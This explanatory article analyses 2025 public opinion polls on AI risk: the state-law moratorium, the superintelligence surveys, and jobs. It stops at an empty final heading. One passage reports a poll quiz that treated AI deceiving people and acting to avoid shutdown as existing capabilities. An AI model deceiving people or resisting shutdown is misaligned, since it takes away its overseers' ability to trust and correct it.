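# Public opinion polls on AI risk in 2025: the ban on state AI laws, superintelligence and jobs

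## Early 2025: how the polls were made, and how the public differed from AI experts

In public opinion polls on AI risk, pollsters ask a sample of people what they expect artificial intelligence to do to them and their country, and what governments should do about it. Pollsters ran many of these surveys in the United States in 2025. They asked about a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, which Congress considered from May to July. They asked whether anyone should build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They also kept asking about jobs, as they had for years. Some results collected weeks apart seem to contradict each other, often because the polls differed in who answered, when, and which replies they could choose from.

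### Reading a poll

Many pollsters use panels, which are groups of people who answer surveys regularly. For a probability panel, the pollster recruits members by random sampling, for instance by writing to addresses picked at random from postal files. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up on their own, and the pollster selects a sample of them that resembles the population. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and its survey of 27 to 30 June 2025 covered 1,112 adult US citizens. Gallup recruits a probability panel by randomly selecting phone numbers and addresses. With either kind of panel, pollsters then weight the answers, so if too few young people reply, each young person's answer counts for more.

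Random recruitment gives nearly every adult a chance of being invited to a poll, but it doesn't ensure that most people agree to take part. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan institute in Washington, runs a probability panel called the American Trends Panel. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) gives the response rates for one of the panel's surveys. About 11% of those approached answered the recruitment survey, 73% of the people then invited agreed to join, 40% of the joiners were still active when the survey began, and 91% of the members sampled replied. Multiplied together, these give an overall response rate of 3%. Pew therefore also depends on weighting, and matches its sample to known figures for age, education, party, religion and volunteering, among others.

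The margin of error is the range around a result that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is at most about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, in percentage points. That gives 3.1 points for 1,013 respondents and 1.3 for 5,410, though Pew's published figure for a sample of 5,410 is 1.6 because weighting reduces precision. The margin doesn't account for slanted wording or for differences between the sample and the population that weighting fails to correct. For an opt-in panel, the calculation also assumes that volunteers resemble everyone else once the pollster has weighted them.

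Any percentage should also appear with the poll's field dates and sponsor. The field dates are the days on which people answered, which can be months before publication. An outside organisation pays for a commissioned poll, and it often has a stake in the answer. The result may still be right, but the sponsor usually chooses the subject and which numbers go in the press release, so the full question is worth finding.

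A poll's results also depend on the answers it offers. In the survey behind Gallup's *AI*, American adults had to choose whether AI was "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use to improve their lives, or "very different from the technological advancements that came before" and a threat to humans and society. They split 49% to 49%. The interviews ran from 2 to 15 June 2025, according to Newsmax's *Gallup Poll* (2025). A journalist could accurately have reported either that about half of Americans see AI as a threat or that about half see it as one more useful technology. But each option combined a view of how new AI is with a view of whether it is harmful, so neither suited someone who thinks AI is unlike anything before it and will do a great deal of good.

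Although the public was evenly split overall, answers also differed widely by how often people used generative AI. Among daily users, 71% chose the reassuring description, compared with 35% of those who never use it. Gallup suggests that acceptance may grow as use expands, but the results are equally consistent with people using AI because they already like it.

Poll results on whether AI does more harm than good depend partly on whether people are offered a middle answer. In Bentley-Gallup (2025), a survey that Gallup runs with Bentley University, people could say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 57% did, while 31% said it does more harm. Quinnipiac University (2025) reported no middle answer in April: 44% expected more harm than good in daily life, 38% expected more good, and 18% gave no opinion. The questions were also worded differently, so the middle answer alone can't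 explain the gap between 31% and 44%. The share choosing "more good" differs more, from at most 12% in Bentley-Gallup to 38% in Quinnipiac, which suggests that many people who choose the middle answer lean mildly towards optimism.

### Pew's comparison of the public and the experts

Pew released its comparison on 3 April 2025, but it surveyed the public between 12 and 18 August 2024 and the experts between 14 August and 31 October 2024. Both surveys closed before the presidential election that November, so the answers about government regulation predate the change of administration.

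The public sample was 5,410 adults from the American Trends Panel. No list of AI experts exists, so Pew's researchers made one from the names of everyone who had presented or published at any of 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, a major machine-learning research meeting, to trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. After the researchers removed people who lived abroad, they had 8,377 names and 7,933 email addresses. The first invitations brought in very few replies, so the researchers paused until the academic year had begun and, after a small trial, offered a $25 gift card. The survey was completed by 1,013 experts, a response rate of 12%.

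Pew weighted the public's answers to match census figures for the adult population. No comparable figures exist for AI experts, so Pew did not weight their answers, which represent only the experts who replied. Of these experts, 74% were men and 21% were women. Students made up 40%, and two-thirds worked at a college or university, while 21% worked at private companies.

Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Another 35% of the public expected a negative effect, 33% expected an equal mix, and 16% weren't sure. Asked about the increased use of AI in daily life, 51% of the public and 15% of the experts felt more concerned than excited. In both groups, 38% felt equally concerned and excited, so the groups differed in which way the rest leaned. Pew Research Center (2025) put the share of the public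 that was more concerned than excited at 50% the following June.

People's expectations for themselves differed even more. While 76% of the experts thought AI was more likely to benefit them than harm them, only 24% of the public did, and a third of the public could not say. On a question closer to catastrophic risk, McClain and colleagues found that 35% of the public thought it extremely or very likely that AI would cause major harm to humans within 20 years, compared with 20% of the experts. The question did not define major harm, so someone thinking of fraud could give the same answer as someone thinking of war.

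### Jobs

Pew found that 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs overall in the United States over 20 years. The pattern was different when Pew asked about ten particular occupations.

| Occupation | Public expecting fewer jobs | Experts expecting fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Factory workers | 67% | 60% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Software engineers | 48% | 50% |
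| Musicians | 45% | 35% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Mental health therapists | 29% | 27% |
| Medical doctors | 28% | 18% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |

Each respondent was asked about only five of the ten occupations, so each expert figure is based on about 500 people and has a margin of error of a little over four points. The two-point gap between experts and the public on therapists is within that margin, but the 29-point gap on truck drivers is far larger. A likely reason for the larger gap is that 51% of experts, but only 19% of the public, told Pew in another question that the AI of 2024 would already do better than people who drive others for a living.

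The average across the ten occupations is 45% for both the public and the experts, so the 25-point gap on jobs in general does not arise because experts think these occupations safer overall. Perhaps more of the experts expect new work to appear elsewhere. On the general question, 19% of them foresaw more jobs, against 5% of the public, and another third of the experts foresaw little difference. The mismatch between the general and occupation-level results may also be an accident of which occupations Pew chose. People who publish on machine learning know what the systems can do, which helps in judging the outlook for truck drivers, but they have no special authority on how a labour market adjusts.

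### Where the two groups agreed

The public and the experts had similar views on regulation. Pew asked whether they worried more that the US government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Among the public, 58% said not far enough, 21% said too far and 21% were not sure. Among the experts, the figures were 56%, 28% and 16%. Majorities of both Democrats (64%) and Republicans (55%), including people who lean towards each party, worried more about too little regulation.

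Most people in both groups doubted that the government would regulate AI well: 62% of the public had little or no confidence that it would, as did 53% of the experts. Slightly different majorities, 59% and 55%, had little or no confidence that US companies would handle AI responsibly. Experts at universities were more likely to lack confidence in companies than those at private companies (60% versus 39%).

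This is solid evidence of a general leaning, since it appears in both samples and both parties, but weaker evidence of views on any particular law. Pew asked which of two errors people feared more. Someone who fears lax regulation may still dislike a given bill, or have no view on whether Washington or the states should write the rules.

### How far the expert figure can be trusted

The makeup of the expert sample affected the overall result because men and women disagreed sharply. McClain and colleagues report that 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the female experts. The sample had about three and a half men for every woman, so the total of 56% is closer to the men's figure. If the sample had been half men and half women, the total would have been the average of the two figures, or about 50%.

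Weighting male and female experts equally narrows the gap with the public from 39 points to about 33. The gap also appears within each sex: 22% of men in the general public expected a positive effect, 41 points below the male experts, and 12% of women did, 24 points below the female experts. Equal weighting may not be right, though, if the field is mostly male. The 56% figure for experts depends partly on who counted as an expert and who answered the email.

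The 88% of listed experts who never completed the survey are a bigger unknown. Among those who replied, 56% were positive. For the whole list to be only as positive as the public, at 17%, about 12% of the nonrespondents would have to be positive. The survey can't rule that out, but such a large difference would be extraordinary among people who publish at the same conferences. A smaller bias, perhaps several points in either direction, is entirely possible, and the published margin of error of 3.1 points does not account for it.

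### Other countries

Americans were among the more worried populations in *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a 25-country Pew report released on 15 October 2025. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults from 8 January to 26 April 2025, by telephone in 13 countries, face to face in ten and through an online probability panel in Australia. The American answers on trust in regulators came from a survey of 3,605 adults in late March, and those on concern came from a survey of 5,023 adults in mid-June.

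Across 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, at about half of adults, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. Even where concern was low, no more than three in ten adults were mainly excited. About half of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with 12% of Kenyans, so some respondents had settled views while others barely knew the subject.

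Across the countries surveyed, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, ranging from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. The median was 53% for trust in the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These medians count India and Greece equally, so they don't measure the views of the world's population. Poushter and colleagues also found that people who liked the United States or China overall were more willing to trust that country to regulate AI, and that in most countries supporters of the governing party trusted their own government more.

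The American figures support that, and they show why a poll's dates matter. In August 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, compared with 54% of Democrats. By March 2025, under a Republican president, 54% of Republicans trusted the country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. Pew worded the two questions differently, so only the order of the parties can be compared, and it had reversed within eight months. Answers to such questions probably depend in large part on what people think of whoever is in charge, rather than on their views of AI regulation.

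A British survey instead asked about uses of AI one at a time. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports the results. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which both do research on AI, paid for the survey. NatCen, a social research organisation, questioned 3,513 UK adults from its own probability panel between 25 October and 24 November 2024. Some 72% supported laws to regulate AI, and 65% said they would be more comfortable if they could appeal an AI's decision to a human. Concern had risen since the 2022/23 survey for five of the six uses that NatCen could compare, all except driverless cars. It rose most for AI that assesses eligibility for welfare, from 44% to 59%.

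In a chapter of the British Social Attitudes series (*BSA 42*), Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) used the same survey to score uses of AI from −3 to +3, subtracting each person's concern about a use from the benefit they saw in it. AI that looks for cancer in scans scored 1.3 among people with left-wing views and 1.4 among those with right-wing views. Mental health chatbots and driverless cars scored below zero with both groups. People may therefore answer a single question about "AI" quite differently depending on whether they are thinking of a cancer scan or a chatbot. The two groups differed over the state's use of AI. Assessing welfare claims scored −0.6 on the left and 0.2 on the right, and police facial recognition scored 0.8 and 1.5. Support for regulating AI was equally high in both groups.

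## May to July 2025: polls on the proposed ban on state AI laws

Pew had found that most Americans worried more about too little regulation of AI than too much, but its findings did not show whether they wanted the federal government or the states to write the rules. Congress took up that question in May 2025, when House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

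The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, by Michael Toscano and Grant Bailey, lists some of the state laws the moratorium put at risk. Utah bars mental health chatbots from advertising to their users, several states require AI companions to disclose that they are not human, and many ban pornographic deepfakes. Supporters of the moratorium argued that state rules would slow the United States in its contest with China, and that Congress would eventually pass national rules. The bill itself contained no national rules. The moratorium's backers included Microsoft, Meta and two White House technology advisers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

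The House passed the bill on 22 May. The Senate's rules keep mainly non-budgetary provisions out of this kind of bill, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal funding. States would have had to comply to remain eligible for additional federal broadband funds, according to lawyers at Covington on the firm's blog Inside Privacy. On 30 June Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had objected to the measure, agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) replied that the exemption covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and that a law against AI-driven harms often has to impose such a burden.

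Blackburn dropped the deal within a day and joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in proposing to delete the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 for their proposal at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

### Three polls in a month

Three organisations with a stake in the outcome commissioned polls while Congress was deciding on the ban. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, had led 77 organisations in opposing it, and published its results in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI* (2025). Scholars at the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, had also criticised the ban. TechNet, a network of technology executives, wanted a single national policy and published its questions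 and results in the *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025).

| Sponsor and pollster | Field dates, 2025 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, with Echelon Insights | 20–22 May | 1,022 voters | A budget-bill provision that would "preempt states from being able to regulate AI" for ten years (sponsor's paraphrase) | 59% oppose, 25% support |
| TechNet, with Morning Consult | 3–4 June | 2,065 registered voters | "A single national development policy" or "50 individual states mandating their own development policies" | 76% national, 24% states |
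| Institute for Family Studies, with YouGov | 18 June | 763 people who voted in 2024 | "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years" | 55% oppose, 18% support, 27% not sure |

Voters opposed the ban by at least two to one. When TechNet asked who should make AI policy, they favored a national policy, the ban's purpose, by three to one. Neither of TechNet's answer choices mentioned stopping states from enforcing laws they had already passed, or a possible decade without federal rules. The moratorium would have suspended the state laws without creating the national policy that 76% chose.

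TechNet's question also required respondents to pick an answer "even if neither is exactly right", with no "don't know" option. Nine other questions about AI policy in the same survey had that option, and between 14% and 23% of respondents chose it. Some of the 76% therefore probably had no firm view.

In TechNet's poll, Morning Consult asked the same people twice whether they preferred a national policy or state policies. The first time, 71% preferred a national policy and 29% preferred state policies. Morning Consult then told respondents that states had considered more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and asked how worried they were that "this fragmented system of AI laws" would make it harder to beat China. Next, it asked whether they agreed with several statements, mostly about the burden on small companies. When it repeated the original question, 76% preferred a national policy. The one-sided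 information therefore added about five points to a margin that was already wide, although even the first time, the question followed others about China and the importance of a national standard.

In its press release, TechNet gave only the 76% and described it as the result "after hearing about options for regulating AI development". In the poll, 69% also agreed that state and local officials "may not have the knowledge and capacity" to spot security weaknesses, and that setting national security standards should not be their job. TechNet put this more strongly in the release, reporting that 69% believed these governments do not have the knowledge or capacity, and left out national security.

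A voter could give the majority answer in all three polls without contradiction. Someone who wants Congress to pass one good AI law, and wants states to be free to act until it does, would oppose the moratorium in the Echelon and YouGov polls and choose the national policy in the Morning Consult poll. If the samples represent the same electorate, the 59% who opposed the ban and the 76% who wanted a national policy add up to 135%, so at least 35% of voters held both views. Using TechNet's earlier figure of 71% in place of 76%, the minimum is 30%.

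Other answers in the same surveys indicate that at least some of the people who chose a single national policy didn't think it would exclude the states. Common Sense Media reports that 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI. In TechNet's survey, 70% agreed that national standards would be crucial and "can still allow states to address concerns related to their own residents".

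### The polls that opponents of the ban paid for

The Institute for Family Studies asked a short question that included no arguments, named no party and offered "not sure" as an answer. But it told respondents what the legislation would block without telling them why anyone wanted to block it. A mention of China or of future federal rules might have persuaded some of the 27% who were unsure to support the moratorium. With 763 respondents, the margin of error is at least 3.5 points, much smaller than the 37-point gap between opponents and supporters. The institute concluded that Americans "strongly oppose" the moratorium, but only 36% of respondents chose that answer, and another 19% were somewhat opposed.

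Echelon finished interviewing on the day the House passed the bill, when few voters can have followed the issue. Its question also tied the moratorium to a budget bill that Democrats had other reasons to dislike, though that can't explain why Republicans opposed the moratorium by 50% to 31%.

The largest numbers in Common Sense Media's release are more doubtful. Brendan Rascius quotes several of the survey's statements in Mahoning Matters' *Trump budget bill would ban AI regulation*, and all of them are worded in the states' favor. For example, 81% agreed that AI is exciting but risky and that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". When Echelon asked about the ban directly, 59% opposed it. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, so the 59% is a much better measure of opposition. TechNet used the same technique to get agreement with the opposite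 position.

The two polls are good evidence that opponents of the ban outnumbered supporters, including among Republicans. Different pollsters asked different questions and found gaps of 34 and 37 points. The polls are weaker evidence of how settled those opinions were.

### How firm was the support for regulation?

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology, interviewed American adults from 25 April to 5 May 2025, before the moratorium was public. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11% were unsure. The share who wanted to maintain the rules was 88% among Democrats and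 79% among Republicans.

Of these people, 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than any other country. Their preference for maintaining rules still suggests that TechNet's argument about China would have had limited force against rules in general. But Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and "maintaining" rules may sound safer than "reducing" them to someone who doesn't know what rules exist. When asked who should write rules for AI companies, 54% chose the government and 53% wanted companies to create a shared set, so some people chose both.

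Researchers at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults from opt-in panels between 30 July and 7 August, and published the results in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One proposal would require AI programs to pass a government-approved test before anyone used them for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. Before giving their opinion, respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, which experts from both sides had reviewed.

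The questionnaire in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) alternated supporting and opposing arguments, ending with an opposing one. This last argument was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests, and 69% found it convincing, the highest figure for any opposing argument. The argument that excessive caution would hurt innovation convinced 60%. The supporting arguments convinced between 77% and 84%, so a large share of people must have found arguments on both sides convincing. In the end, 79% favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents.

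Some of that support was lukewarm. Just before the final question, respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Only 70% gave it more than 5, so at least nine points of the 79% came from people who found it tolerable at best. Most respondents supported testing after reading the main objections to it, but everyone read the arguments before answering, so the survey can't show how many people changed their minds because of them. Like Gallup's question, it also doesn't show whether people want states to write the rules, because the proposal was for the federal government.

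### Did the polls influence the Senate?

There is no direct evidence that the polls persuaded senators. The 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium is weak evidence of what persuaded anyone, because it came after the compromise had collapsed. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, so Cruz voted to remove his own provision.

Axios (2025) reported that Republican opponents valued their own states' AI laws and disliked the threat to popular internet grants. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell credited 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, and organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Her account of the campaign mentions letters, a roundtable and a floor speech, but no poll.

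Campaigners cited the Echelon results when they announced a petition to the Senate in Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce*. After the Senate voted to remove the ban, Common Sense Media (2025) said that senators had "listened to the rising and bipartisan chorus of opposition". Alexandra Reeve Givens, who leads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Gross (2025), in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, that the vote reflected how unpopular unregulated AI is among voters and legislators. Both groups had opposed the ban, and neither identified in its statement a vote that polling had changed.

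The polls probably did not have a large effect, because Blackburn made her deal with Cruz when both polls showing opposition to the ban were already public, and because few voters rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. The polls may have had an indirect effect by reassuring governors and attorneys general that opposing the ban was safe, but that is a guess.

### Preemption since July 2025

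Republicans soon tried again, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add preemption (federal law overriding state law) to the annual defence bill. On 21 November the Institute for Family Studies' *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) reported 57% opposition and 19% support, close to the June figures. The institute claimed "majorities across parties", but its own breakdown, in the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*, shows that less than half of Trump voters were opposed (43%), with 25% in favour and 32% unsure.

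*National AI Toplines* (2025) reports a survey of 2,257 likely voters conducted on 24 and 25 November by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group. One question described a bill to prevent states from passing AI laws, without naming a party. Overall, 52% said states should be allowed to make their own laws and 35% said they should not. Republicans also favoured allowing state laws, by 47% to 41%. A later question described preemption in the defence bill as a Republican policy that Democrats opposed, and Republicans then favoured preemption by 44% to 32%. That question also included arguments about innovation and national security, so party labels may not account for the whole reversal, but the change suggests that Republican opposition to preemption was not very firm.

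In the Demand Progress poll, 53% preferred a minimum federal standard that states could add to, an option TechNet had left out, while 34% preferred a single national standard with no state additions. Republicans leaned towards the single standard, by 46% to 38%. This question came after the ones that named the parties, which may have widened the partisan gap.

After Congress left preemption out of the defence bill, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. It did not repeal any state law, and by June 2026 states were increasingly passing new ones, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard",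 and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and so are overridden by them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Proposals in Congress became narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest AI developers to publish information about risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. States could not impose new obligations on developers in those three areas, but could still protect minors and regulate companies that use AI. Unlike the moratorium, the bill would replace the state rules it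 displaced with federal ones.

Polls about the moratorium therefore don't settle what voters would think of it. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 50% said states should be allowed to do so until Congress passes a law, 20% said states should be allowed to set their own rules, 16% said they should not regulate AI and 14% were not sure. These answers would reconcile the 2025 polls, because 70% would let states act now, but most of that group chose an answer under which state power might end once Congress acted.

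It is less clear whether voters want states to stop regulating AI once Congress passes a law. Demand Progress had found that 56% favoured letting states add rules even after Congress set a standard, and 31% were opposed. The AI Policy Institute did not offer that option, so its respondents may have chosen "until Congress passes federal legislation" as the closest answer to a shared system. A May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from voter files, also suggests support for sharing responsibility. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 51% gave the federal government a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation and 39% gave the states as much.

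By 17 September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. On 19 November, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to what she called "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one. That is close to the option that 53% had preferred in Demand Progress's poll a year earlier. Congress had still passed no law overriding state AI rules ten days later, when Broadband Breakfast reviewed the dispute. Democratic majorities take over both chambers in January, and in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects them to make a federal standard more likely but not to end the patchwork of state laws.

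## September and October 2025: polls on superintelligence and human extinction

The moratorium polls asked who should regulate AI. Campaign groups also commissioned polls on whether governments should let companies build the most powerful systems at all. In an early one, YouGov surveyed 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025 for ControlAI, a non-profit focused on AI risks. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reported that 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI models and that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

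At least 27% of adults therefore wanted proof of safety without supporting the ban. Support for a ban also depended on what it covered. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) lists 75% support for prohibiting AI that could break out of its environment, 63% for AI that could improve itself, and the same 60% for AI smarter than humans. The 15-point gap may exist because an AI that escapes is plainly malfunctioning, while one smarter than humans might be useful. ControlAI gives only the share who supported each measure, so the 40% who didn't support the smarter-than-human ban could be mostly opponents or mostly people with no opinion.

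ControlAI released the poll with a statement in which 16 lawmakers from both major parties asked for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Labour had promised such rules before the 2024 election, but its government repeatedly delayed the bill. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's director, told Perrigo that the British public was "very clear about what they want". His description fits the 87% result but somewhat overstates the 60% result.

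### The Future of Life Institute poll

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also paired a poll with a statement, published on 22 October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supported it. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Because the statement made public support a condition, the institute could use a poll to argue that companies didn't have it.

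Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October by text message and through an online panel. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes all the respondents as randomly selected but does not name the panel or say how its members joined. The stated margin of error of 2.2 points does not account for weighting.

The survey covered expert-level AI, meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, and "superhuman AI", the poll's term for superintelligence. Respondents read a description of each, with examples. The examples for superhuman AI ranged from new scientific discoveries to planning that could outmanoeuvre human organisations. Respondents then read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build superhuman AI, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme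 risks.

That last sentence is even-handed. But the description also told respondents that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, without mentioning any researchers who doubt this. That may have made some people more cautious.

Respondents next rated reasons for and against building each kind of AI. Majorities accepted every listed benefit as a good reason to build superhuman AI, from solving major scientific challenges (67%) to expanding human capabilities and consciousness (53%). Every listed risk also struck a majority as a good reason not to build it, led by human extinction and loss of control (66% each). At least a third of adults must therefore have accepted both the scientific benefits and the risk of extinction as good reasons. The benefits were more persuasive for expert-level AI, with 83% accepting curing diseases as a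 reason to build it, while 64% accepted the most persuasive risk, AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways, as a reason not to.

23% called human extinction a "bad" reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some probably think the danger is far-fetched. Others may have misread an awkward scale and chosen "bad" because extinction would be bad.

### What the 64% wanted

Respondents also chose a position on whether and how developers should proceed. The figures below combine results from Bryson Gillette and the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The remaining 4% or so fall outside these groups.

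| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The institute's headline figure of 64% for superhuman AI is the sum of the first two rows. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later posting of the October press release, describes it as the share who think superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe. Nearly half of those people had chosen "never". People who chose "never" would presumably support a prohibition too, so the 64% is reasonable evidence of support for the statement's main demand. But if scientists did agree that superintelligence was safe, 34% of adults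 would be ready to lift the ban and 30% would want to keep it.

Most adults (67%) thought someone would develop superhuman AI, while 23% thought governments or technical obstacles would prevent it. At least 31% must therefore have objected to building it under current conditions but expected it to happen anyway.

The same poll has a second 64% figure that is easy to confuse with the first. Bryson Gillette also asked people to rate several approaches to advanced AI, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. On the same list, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development (12% opposed it), and about as many supported regulation like that for pharmaceuticals. People could support any number of approaches, so at least 37% backed both the pause and slow development. The two are compatible if development resumes slowly after the pause.

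### "95% of Americans"

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", and Nolan repeated the line in Fortune. In the poll, 5% wanted developers to build superhuman AI "as quickly as possible", and Tegmark counted everyone else as opposed to a race, including about 11% who accepted development through normal business processes, the 16% whose position was ambiguous, and those who gave no position.

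In Tegmark's defence, someone who accepts ordinary commercial development may still dislike a race. But the institute also described the 5% as the only people who supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". Bryson Gillette grouped both permissive answers as continued development "under current conditions", which makes the figure 16%. About four times as many Americans objected to building superhuman AI under current conditions as accepted it, which is a strong result, but the 95% figure exaggerates it.

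The 5% also depends on how the question was asked. When people rated approaches one at a time, 39% of those who knew least about AI supported unrestricted development. That group made up 15% of adults, so those supporters alone were about 6% of the whole sample, more than the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible".

### Agreement, knowledge and caution

The same group's most popular approach was heavy regulation, followed by an immediate pause. This suggests that some people agreed with whatever the pollster put to them. The evidence is clearer among people who work in AI or machine learning. Of these, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavy regulation, so some must have supported both.

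The 73% for heavy regulation and the 64% for a pause therefore deserve less weight than the 64% on superhuman AI. On that question each person had to choose one position, so nobody could add to the total by agreeing with everything. The institute gave the 73% equal prominence, calling it "overwhelming support".

The best argument for the poll is that the people who knew most about AI were the most cautious, which suggests that the public's caution doesn't come from ignorance. Bryson Gillette asked respondents whether AI could already do each of 16 things, such as translate correctly or run a successful company. Of those who got at least 12 right, 72% would never develop superhuman AI or would develop it only once it was proven safe, compared with 49% of those who got seven or fewer right. Among the high scorers, 79% accepted possible extinction as a good reason not to build it, compared with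 48% of the low scorers.

Some of that gap may come from the quiz itself, whose correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who has followed news about AI's dangers would know both, so a high score partly measures exposure to alarming stories. Careless respondents would also score badly and spread their answers more evenly over the options, making low scorers look less worried than they are. People who *said* they were knowledgeable were less cautious, with 46% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supporting unrestricted development. Still, informed people seem to have been no less cautious than others, at least when knowledge is measured by the quiz rather than by self-rating.

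The result applies to the systems respondents had just read about, and views of AI in general were milder. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults from 7 to 16 October 2025, starting two days after Bryson Gillette's poll ended. It found "mixed views" about AI, with people seeing both risks and benefits.

### How many people expect AI to end humanity?

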